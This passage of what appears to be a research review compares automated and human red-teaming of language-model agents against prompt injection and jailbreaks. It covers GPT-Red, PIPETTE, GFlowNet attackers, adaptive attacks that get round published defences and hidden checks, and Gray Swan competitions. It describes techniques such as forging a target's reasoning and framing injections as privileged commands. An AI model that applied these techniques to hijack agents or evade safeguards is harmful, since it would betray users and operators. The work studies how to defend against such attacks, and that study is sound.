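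Tava's result is a partial counterexample, since a defender that learned delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. However, Tava used one small defender, and OpenAI also saw collapse with one defender. RL-Hammer's attackers trained against two targets and still converged on one pattern, but their reward was highest for an attack that broke both targets at once, which encourages a universal attack. GPT-Red gets its reward from one defender at a time, so it can benefit from tailoring attacks to each one. The three results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's view that the range of defenders matters.

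A greater difficulty is that an attacker can use different strategies across defenders but only one against each. RL-Hammer's attackers also transferred badly between some targets, and each relied on a single pattern. An attacker that had found nine narrow strategies, one for each of nine defenders, could produce the transfer result that OpenAI reports, yet it would test any particular model in only one way. Variety over time has the same problem. An attacker that abandons each strategy when the defenders learn to resist it exposes many weaknesses during training, but an evaluation that uses the final attacker may cover only the last few strategies.

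OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's attempts are highly diverse even within one environment, which would answer this objection. However, the evidence is "qualitative inspection", meaning that researchers read some of the attacks. Inspection is useful here, because it exposed the false variety in RL-Hammer's attacks after automatic measures had missed it. But it is much better at showing which techniques are present than which are absent, because someone reading a sample will probably miss the rare ones. OpenAI gives no count of techniques with this claim, so nobody can compare GPT-Red with the attackers in the *AutoPI* audit.

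The other gap is that all the models in the loop come from one company's line. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, it trained against OpenAI's own models, and its attacks hardened GPT-5.6. If models in this line almost never generate a certain technique, self-play has nothing to reinforce, the defenders won't train against the technique, and GPT-5.6 will be tested without it. Adding more defenders from the same line doesn't fix this.

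How much this matters is unclear. Kim and colleagues compared models' exam answers and found that models from the same company shared only slightly more errors than models from different companies, so an attacker from a rival laboratory might have many of the same gaps. A shared origin may even help in some cases, because an attacker that reasons in the same style as its target can more easily forge the target's reasoning, and GPT-Red's most effective technique relies on such forgery. It is therefore probably better to add attackers from other laboratories than to replace GPT-Red.

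OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks that develop over a conversation, and jailbreaks. Its results are therefore mainly evidence about injections in text.

OpenAI could measure much of this with what it already has. It could draw a random sample of GPT-Red's successful attacks on a single target, have people label the techniques, and repeat this with an attacker from another company. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red closely follows examples and general guidance about strategy. An evaluator could therefore take a published list of techniques and prompt GPT-Red to use each one, which would at least show whether the techniques it doesn't use unprompted work on GPT-5.6.

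## Experiments that train defences on the attacks found

If a developer trains a model on attacks found by an attacker that relies on a few techniques, the model may remain vulnerable to other techniques. To test this, researchers collect the attacks that one attacker found, train the target to resist them, and attack it again with methods it hasn't seen. If training on similar attacks protects the target less well than training on varied ones, a narrow attacker leaves weaknesses that the training doesn't fix.

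### A larger collection without better protection

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test for prompt injection in *PIPETTE*. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, on 560 pairs of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal. They kept every injection that worked, then trained the target model on each attacker's collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to take the same actions with the injection present as it took without it. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions and gets a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

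The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. One of them, ChatInject, is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that fills a grid of attacks, could each make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column gives results for He and colleagues' own attacker.

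| Target and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The two performed about equally on Llama. Yet in three of the four setups, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

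The test has only 40 tasks, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. If two models were equally robust, a gap of at least eight tasks would still appear about one time in ten. In each of the other three setups, the gap was only one or two tasks. Across those three, 24 of 120 tasks were hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks and 22 after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's extra attacks therefore seems to have given no extra protection, but the evidence that it made the model worse comes mostly from one comparison.

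The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend. He et al. chose them because fixed attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B on every one. Attack success rates across all of AgentDojo would probably be lower.

### Rewarding attacks that known strategies cannot explain

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith was applying the same few strategies to more tasks. Rewording an old strategy can satisfy both older attackers' incentives for variety, so PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead:

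1. A small language model reads each injection that works and writes one or more records. Each record names a strategy and explains, without details of the task, how the text diverts the agent.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. The program finds 32 *components*, which are vectors chosen so that a weighted sum of only a few of them comes close to any given explanation. A language model then gives each component a name and a description.
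4. When the attacker finds another injection that works, the program expresses its explanation as a sum of components. A larger model grades how completely the five most heavily weighted components account for the injection. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this grade is the *explainability score* (ES).
5. The attacker gets an extra reward of 1 − ES for a success and no extra reward for a failure.
6. Every 25 training steps, the program adds the poorly explained successes to its records and finds the components again. A strategy that was new is now known, and repeating it earns little.

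The third step minimises

½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + α‖*Γ*‖₁

where the columns of *X* are the explanations, the columns of *D* are the components, and *Γ* holds the weights. The first term penalises sums that miss the explanations, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The sums matter because one injection can combine strategies. One component that He and colleagues describe is pretending that the user's task is already finished, and another is presenting the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own workflow. An injection that does both matches neither component closely, but the two together explain it, so it earns little extra reward.

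He and colleagues used the same score to check their suspicion. They built components from each attacker's collection as it grew and graded how well these explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine intervals, and PIPETTE's later reached about 0.60. These results fit the idea that the older attackers' later successes mostly repeated earlier ones. But He and colleagues have not compared the grader with human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker had trained on a reward that uses the same kind of score.

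Protection against new attacks is a better test, and training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the most protection in all four setups. Across the four, new attacks succeeded on 15 of 160 tasks against models trained on PIPETTE's attacks, compared with 33 for models trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for those trained on PISmith's.

After supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama completed 29.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with about 16% after training on either of the other collections and 40.2% with no such training. An agent that refuses tasks or has become unable to do them also avoids hijacking, but this difference in completion rates means that doesn't explain PIPETTE's lead.

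PIPETTE's attacker can earn the extra reward only for attacks it writes, so the defence still won't train on a technique the attacker never tries. Any search that learns from its successes has this limitation.

### PIPETTE's complete defence

PIPETTE also changes how the target agent learns from the attacks. The agent learns to check, before each action, whether the data it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. The training program also rewards individual tokens. It compares how likely the agent would have been to write each token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it, and reinforces the tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it.

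The table gives results before and after the complete training. The fixed-attack figures are averages over five attacks, each tested on 420 cases. The two searches used the 40 hard tasks.

| Target | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | not tested | not tested | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
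| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 40.0% → 2.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 50.0% → 5.0% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

These results are strong, and ordinary work was almost unaffected. Under attack from the two searches, however, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task in 87.5% to 90% of cases, down from 97.5%. Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter attacker model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget may achieve more. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so they could not have found any weaknesses that the training itself created.

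The complete defence is weaker evidence about the effect of variety than the first comparison, because it changes the training method as well as the attacks. An ablation on Qwen3-4B separates the parts of the method. Training on PIPETTE's attacks with the simple reward for success cut ChatInject's ASR from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token reward cut it to 1.4% and raised ordinary task completion from 59.8% to 64.9%. Most of the protection against this attack was therefore present without the new method, which mainly preserved the agent's usefulness.

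### An earlier result that is weaker than it looks

Earlier in 2026, the same group reported a case in which training on narrow attacks seemed to make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and on attacks from RL-Hammer, which clustered around two templates. The attack success rate on InjecAgent, a family of attacks they kept out of training, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

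However, 25.7% matches the group's figure for the model with no defence, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole training and can't isolate what the clustered attacks added. The average ASR over five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, although this may overstate the improvement because two of the five families are the templates that RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered around. The result still shows that training on a narrow set of attacks can improve a model's average while making it more vulnerable to one kind of attack.

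The study also ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies, and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each 50-step phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's ASR against these models rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With it, the ASR fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour the reward, but the two runs finished only five points apart. Known strategies explained the first-phase attacks about equally well in both runs, so something other than variety must have caused the 30-point difference at the start.

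### Larger contrasts in jailbreak research

Other researchers have compared attackers by training a separate copy of the target on the attacks each one found, then testing each copy against the other attackers. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) made a simple change to an attacker designed to find varied prompts. They periodically trained the target on the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stopped earning rewards, and then reset the attacker. The modified attacker still broke a model trained on the original attacker's attacks 31.28% of the time, while the original broke a model trained on the modified attacker's attacks only 0.07% of the time.

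Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, got a similar result with a different remedy. Their attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model trained to write each attack *y* with probability

π(*y*) = *R*(*y*) / *Z*

where *R*(*y*) is the attack's reward and *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Two equally good attacks should then appear equally often. Estimating *Z* makes training unstable, so Kwon and colleagues compare pairs of attacks, for which *Z* cancels out.

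The new GFlowNet produced far more distinct attacks than an ordinary attacker or an older GFlowNet, at a similar success rate. Each made 1,024 attacks, and those with similar text count as one distinct attack. The ordinary attacker succeeded 91.7% of the time with three distinct attacks, the older GFlowNet 93.8% with about 18, and the new one 92.6% with 134. The next table shows the results after training, averaged over three trials.

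| Attacker | Untrained target | Trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks | Trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 83.2% | 0.75% |

The two GFlowNets started with almost the same success rate over the same number of attacks and differed mainly in how varied their attacks were. Training the target on Rainbow Teaming's attacks protected it against further Rainbow Teaming attacks but hardly at all against the new attacker.

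Both studies used small models and attacks that mostly ask outright for something harmful, so two attacks counted as distinct may differ in subject more than in technique. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score in the tables. Kwon and colleagues took much of their setup from Yun and colleagues, so their result is a partial replication.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the defence training fixed and changed only the source of the attacks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on PAIR's attacks, its average harm score under five kinds of attack fell by 28.6%. When they used attacks from a model that had learned by reinforcement learning without templates, the score fell by 43.2%, even though PAIR was one of the five test attacks, which favoured the PAIR-trained model.

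This shows that the source of the attacks matters, but the better source may not have been the more varied one. The trained attacker had converged on fictional framings, and the defended model learned to refuse requests involving fiction in general, complying with only 8% of harmless requests set in games or stories. Translation into rare languages became slightly more effective on one of the two sets of requests, with the harm score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. A narrow attacker can still produce good training data if it relies on a technique that many other attacks use, as many jailbreaks use fiction.

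*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), may come closest to testing the effect of variety on its own. He and colleagues cite it for the finding that robustness to unseen jailbreaks depends on the variety of the training attacks, not only their number. PIPETTE's components and explainability score come from the same work. In their task-alignment study, He and colleagues also cite it for the observation that later jailbreaks often recombine strategies from earlier ones. If so, a model that has seen most of the components is partly prepared for new combinations of them.

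### Other reasons a collection might protect better

PISmith's attacks did no better than RL-Hammer's even though PISmith supplied 67% more of them, so the number of examples can't explain that result. PIPETTE supplied the most, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, which could explain some of its lead. But a further 16% is unlikely to account for a drop from 19 hijacked tasks to eight, since the 67% increase gave no clear benefit.

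A difference in how the attackers sampled tasks is harder to dismiss. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 task pairs at each training step, while the other two worked on four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE's attacker worked on each pair about five times on average, and the others fewer than two. PIPETTE's collection of attacks may therefore have covered the tasks more evenly as well as using more strategies.

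A defender might also learn more from harder attacks, however varied they are. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the same 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when trained against the larger of two attackers. A more capable attacker may write harder attacks, more varied attacks, or both. PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.5% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and PISmith broke 68.75%, so they were about equally effective, but a defender could still learn more from one's attacks than from the other's.

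Chance differences between training runs seriously weaken the smaller comparisons. Yun and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds. Models trained on attacks found by three older attackers blocked 88%, 89% and 89% of attacks on average, but results varied by 7 to 15 points across seeds, so a single run could have put the three in any order. Each rate in PIPETTE's first comparison comes from one trained model, so variation of that size could reverse the order of PISmith and RL-Hammer. Chance is a less convincing explanation for PIPETTE's lead in all four setups, or for the gap between 22.5% and 0.03% that Kwon and colleagues found over three trials.

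A defender can also become vulnerable again to earlier attacks when the attacker moves on to new ones, as *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Their method rewards the attacker for filling a grid of 120 combinations of harm and style, and retrains the defender on old attacks that still look dangerous. It improved robustness to unseen attacks, but because it combines both changes, the overall improvement doesn't show how much came from the variety of attacks.

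A cleaner experiment would start from one large pool of successful attacks with labelled techniques. Researchers would draw two training sets from it, one using five techniques and the other thirty, matched in size, tasks and success rate. They would then train several models on each set from different seeds. PIPETTE's collections already include strategy records, so most of the material exists. Nobody has yet done this for prompt injection, so the evidence for training on varied attacks comes from several imperfect comparisons that mostly agree.

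### Why a gap in one attacker is not yet a shared gap

In all these experiments, one attacker supplies the training data and another tests the defence for weaknesses the first one missed. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time against the defence trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks, which showed that it could find weaknesses the older attacker had missed. These experiments can't detect weaknesses that both attackers miss.

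PIPETTE's tests illustrate this. For Qwen3.6-27B, the attacker that produced the training data began as a copy of the target, and the attacker in both test searches was another Qwen model. The results for Llama and GPT-OSS are more reassuring, because the training and test attackers came from different families and the searches still succeeded on no more than 10% of the tasks. But language models from different developers also share many errors, so these results reduce the concern without removing it.

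If two evaluators tend to miss the same weaknesses, training a model on the attacks one of them found makes the other a worse check. Suppose a target has 100 weaknesses. A developer and an outside evaluator each find 80, and because their attackers are similar, 12 of the 20 weaknesses that each misses are the same. The developer then trains the target to fix all 80 it found, which leaves 20. The outside evaluator finds eight of these, where an independent one would have found 16. Its count has fallen by 90%, while the true number of weaknesses has fallen by 80%. It now misses 60% of the remaining weaknesses, compared with 20% before the training.

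## Comparisons with human attackers and with the evaluations laboratories publish

If two evaluators use attacker models with similar tendencies, neither evaluation is a good check on the other. Human attackers are the obvious alternative, since their ideas don't come from a language model's prior. Two public competitions in 2025 give the best measure so far of what human attackers add.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

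Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions to the target's prompt, some train the target on attacks, some filter its inputs, and two run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence they chose the attackers they thought most likely to break it:

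- Gradient search (GCG) attacked one jailbreak defence, called RPO, and succeeded 96% of the time.
- An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning attacked four defences. It had no safety training, received the methods section of each defence's paper, and revised each attack over five rounds. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against another jailbreak defence, Circuit Breakers.
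- An evolutionary search attacked eight defences against prompt injection, using tasks from AgentDojo.
- More than 500 people attacked AgentDojo tasks in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which targets had a defence.

Like Rainbow Teaming, the evolutionary search keeps its strongest attacks in a grid, but it sorts them by length and diversity instead of by technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new attacks based on a selection of earlier ones, their scores and the target's responses. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares the search with the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo.

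| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack / search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack / search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% |
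| PIGuard (filter) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who used only that attack would have learned nothing about how the defences differ. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

In the Gemini column, the same model is both attacker and target. This may not be why Gemini was easier to break than GPT-5 Mini, because the search also broke an undefended Llama 3.3 70B every time.

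The search also worked better when the attacker model knew about the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker model full details of how MELON works, it quickly found a way round the hidden check, and the success rate rose to 95%.

### People against the search

People and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries, and each one was broken by at least one person. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

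The 100% figure comes from comparing as many as several hundred people per scenario, each starting from different ideas, with a single run of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search a lot, because its results varied widely from run to run. If each new run had a 20% chance of breaking a scenario that the first run missed, ten more runs would break 89% of such scenarios. The gap between the search and the best individual is only about two scenarios, and people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, so the gap is weak evidence about whether a skilled person beats a good search.

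Longer runs probably wouldn't have raised the success rate to 100%, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The roughly nine scenarios it failed to break needed either a luckier start or an idea that Gemini rarely proposes. Running the search 20 more times on those scenarios would help to distinguish these explanations. Any scenarios that the search still failed to break might require techniques it lacks, and labelling the human attacks that broke them would show which ones.

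The share of human attackers' submissions that succeed is a poor measure of how well a defence works. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The rates were 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. These defences probably did not make the model so much weaker, and participants may have submitted more attacks that they already knew worked. The share of scenarios that at least one person broke is less sensitive to this, though it still depends on how many people tried.

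### Whether the choice of attacker model matters

Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm has much effect on how well the attack works. They tried two, the grid and a simpler search with a single pool. The grid did better in a few settings, so they used it everywhere else without tuning it.

This belief is plausible for success rates, because a capable model writes every attack in both versions. It doesn't extend to the choice of that model, because they report using only Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker in the search, and Panfilov and colleagues found that success rates rise steeply with the attacker's capability. It also doesn't extend to technique coverage, which changed with the search in the *AutoPI* audit even though the attacker model stayed the same.

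The attacks that Gemini wrote give a hint about its prior. Without specific instructions, it tried several encodings, several languages, and formats ranging from program code to poems. In the audit, PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo, all running on Qwen models, never succeeded with six techniques, including encoding and language switching. Gemini may propose these two more readily than Qwen does. But Nasr and colleagues list what their search tried, while the audit counted only what worked, so Qwen may also have tried them and failed. Running AutoDojo again with Gemini as the attacker, and labelling the failures as well, would test this with little effort.

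Gemini's variety had limits of its own. On a first look through its attacks, Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was completely new.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan organised a larger competition, sponsored by AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use office and household tools, write code, or operate a screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts.

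Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus in 13. Successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked, although some later successes reused earlier attacks.

Requiring concealment lowers the rates further. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but met the other criteria in only about a quarter to a half of those cases. A developer who cares about the harmful action whether or not the user notices it should use the higher rates.

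Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, none worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which would make attacks appear to transfer better than they do.

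RL-Hammer reports a different pattern, in which the attacker trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever broke GPT-4o. A trained attacker can exploit quirks of the one model it was trained against, while a human competitor who wants to score on 13 models has a reason to look for attacks that work on most of them. A developer with a small budget might therefore get more from a few dozen human attacks on the most robust model available than from thousands of attacks on a weak one.

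### What people add, and their own habits

The successful attacks included five families of nearly identical texts that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest family, 63 attacks all written by one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It presents the situation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the agent treats the planted text as a privileged command.

In PIAtlas, a simulated setting would count at least partly as scenario framing. Scenario framing accounted for only about 4% of the successes in *AutoPI*'s full sweep, and the fiction technique in that class never worked for the three rival attackers. So one person made wide use of a kind of attack that brought model attackers little success, although the targets were different.

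The same result shows how much a human evaluation depends on who takes part. Each of the next three families also came from one person, and a random half of the 464 participants would have about a one in 16 chance of including all four of these people. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that people and models concentrate on different failures, and the competition shows that people's attacks are concentrated too. Dziemian and colleagues warn that some participants made many attempts using one strategy, and that people may have converged on similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques. Prizes also influence what people write. In the earlier competition, every token in an attack lowered the score, which favoured short attacks over elaborate ones. A participant who asks a chatbot to draft attacks also reintroduces the attacker prior.

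Models can attack at a larger scale than people. *AutoPI*'s full sweep sent more attacks to one target than all 464 people in the competition sent to 13 models, and took about 96 hours on a graphics processor. OpenAI thinks existing red-teaming methods don't scale and have become a bottleneck.

Models can also have a higher success rate than human attackers. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios that OpenAI rebuilt from a 2025 Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for people. The human figure may be a weak baseline because the target, GPT-5.1, joined the competition only for its last round, so people had less time to attack it than to attack the other models.

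People and GPT-Red also arrived at a similar idea. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, planting fake reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%. GPT-Red's most effective technique was also to forge the target's reasoning, so its best technique was within human reach. GPT-Red's success rate was far higher, but the two rates aren't comparable, because 4.3% is an average over 13 models and thousands of attempts of varying quality. Still, the results fit a division of labour in which people come up with an idea and a trained model makes it reliable.

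### Techniques in benchmarks and in live attacks

Neither competition measured technique coverage against a shared list. Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas to compare existing collections of injections, and *AutoPI* summarises two of the findings. The usual agent benchmarks for testing defences contain attacks from only two to four of the six classes. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were far more common in attacks against a live defence than in curated collections.

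A benchmark can't detect weaknesses to classes of attack that it omits. Two laboratories that rely on the same fixed benchmark therefore have the same blind spots for those classes, even if they never discuss testing. This correlation of 1 between their blind spots is an unusually clear case, and it is easy to fix by adding attacks from the missing classes.

The difference between live and curated attacks may come partly from the defences, since people who face a filter have good reason to disguise their requests and people writing examples for a dataset do not. The three rival attackers in the *AutoPI* audit missed encoding and language switching, which are forms of the obfuscation that live attackers favour. But their target had no filter, so obfuscation would have gained them little. Repeating the audit with a filter would show whether these attackers learn to disguise their text when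 they need to.

Real attacks also combine techniques. The median template in curated data uses three techniques from two classes, whereas *AutoPI*'s sweep builds each injection from one sub-technique. Thirty-four techniques can form 561 pairs and 5,984 sets of three, so an evaluation can test every technique and still leave most combinations untried.

### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) argues for automated red teaming because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that adapting the attacks to the defences raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases on Gemini 2.0. Google also began to train Gemini on a wide range of attacks, because it feared that training on hand-written ones would not protect the model against new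 kinds.

By October 2026, Google was rewarding its red-teaming system for finding new ways to manipulate the target rather than new wordings, according to *AutoPI*'s summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The reward addresses the failure seen in RL-Hammer, whose attacker reworded one pattern. However, Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the reward works.

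The turn-injection result for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from the same report. The model survived 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection. In at least 24% of the scenarios, the restricted attacker must have succeeded where the general attacker failed, and a developer who had run both would report survival of at most 36%. A reward for novelty may not stop a general attacker from underusing a technique, because it encourages the attacker to find the technique but not to keep using it until it works well. Testing the important techniques one at a time avoids this problem but requires a separate budget for each.

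Anthropic also warns, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". The card gives a rare example of training that moved a weakness from one type of input to another. According to *AutoPI*, after Anthropic trained early versions of the model to recognise injections in tool results, they became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text pasted in by the user. Gray Swan's scenarios would have missed this, because they place the injection in outside material such as a web page or a file, but Anthropic evidently tested more than one route into the model.

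Some published attack success rates are now close to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 worked in any of 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that in a test by Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample, zero successes rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about 2.3% for that attacker, but not for a different one. GPT-5 Mini also scored zero against AgentDojo's fixed attack, and the search then succeeded against it 75% of the time. Opus 5 faced a harder test, so its result deserves more weight. The Gray Swan figure is hard to compare with Google's, though, because it covers 15 attempts and Google's covers 150.

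### Shared tests, attackers and contractors

The laboratories' evaluations share several parts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan built its competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan ran it six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan also makes an attacker model called Shade, which Anthropic and Reflection have both used. Google's automated system includes a version of TAP, according to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, and Microsoft's PyRIT also includes TAP.

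| Shared part | Users | What all of them could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Anthropic, OpenAI, Reflection | Attacks that build up over several turns, since the agent gets only one |
| Shade | Anthropic, Reflection | Techniques that Shade seldom writes |
| TAP | Google, Microsoft | Techniques that meet only refusals until a later rewrite |
| Attacks from the competition | Partner laboratories, UK and US institutes | Techniques that the participants don't know or don't try |

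TAP is probably the weakest of the four links, because two companies can run it with different attacker models, which would give them different first proposals. A shared attacker such as Shade is a stronger link because it has the same prior in every test. Shared scenarios fix the goal and where the attacker can write, but not the technique.

Different attackers may still break the same scenarios. When Damianakis and Psounis ran three model attackers on Gray Swan's 41 scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, PIMiner broke 16, CtH 15 and the *AutoPI* sweep 14. Only two of the sweep's 14 were scenarios that neither of the others broke, compared with about five expected if the attackers' successes were independent. Some scenarios are surely easier than others, and that may fully explain the overlap. Either way, adding the sweep to the other two attackers would do little to change a laboratory's count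 of breakable scenarios.

Sharing lets every developer test against the same scenarios, which makes results comparable, and gives small companies access to hundreds of skilled attackers they could never recruit alone. Dziemian and colleagues send each partner laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and send government institutes the full set, so weaknesses get fixed sooner. However, once a developer has trained on these attacks, they test its models less well, for the same reason that an outside evaluator is less useful when its attacker resembles the developer's.

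Human testing makes evaluations more independent when the attackers or the targets change. Gray Swan plans new scenarios for each competition, which prevents developers from tuning a model to the old ones. It is also running a three-week bug bounty, sponsored by several laboratories, in which people attack agents in the form that customers use. In addition to its automated system, Google has its own human red team and pays outsiders who report weaknesses. These programmes have different attackers and targets. Repeated competitions on one platform are less independent, because many of the same people may return with the same techniques.

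The CAISI hijacking test, in which red teamers wrote new attacks for one particular model, is a good example of a more independent check. A laboratory could run a similar test with a small group of people who have seen neither the competition's attacks nor those of the laboratory's automated attacker. Afterwards, it could label the techniques in all three collections and publish the number of attempts and successes for each technique. This would show outsiders which techniques only human attackers had found, without revealing a working attack.
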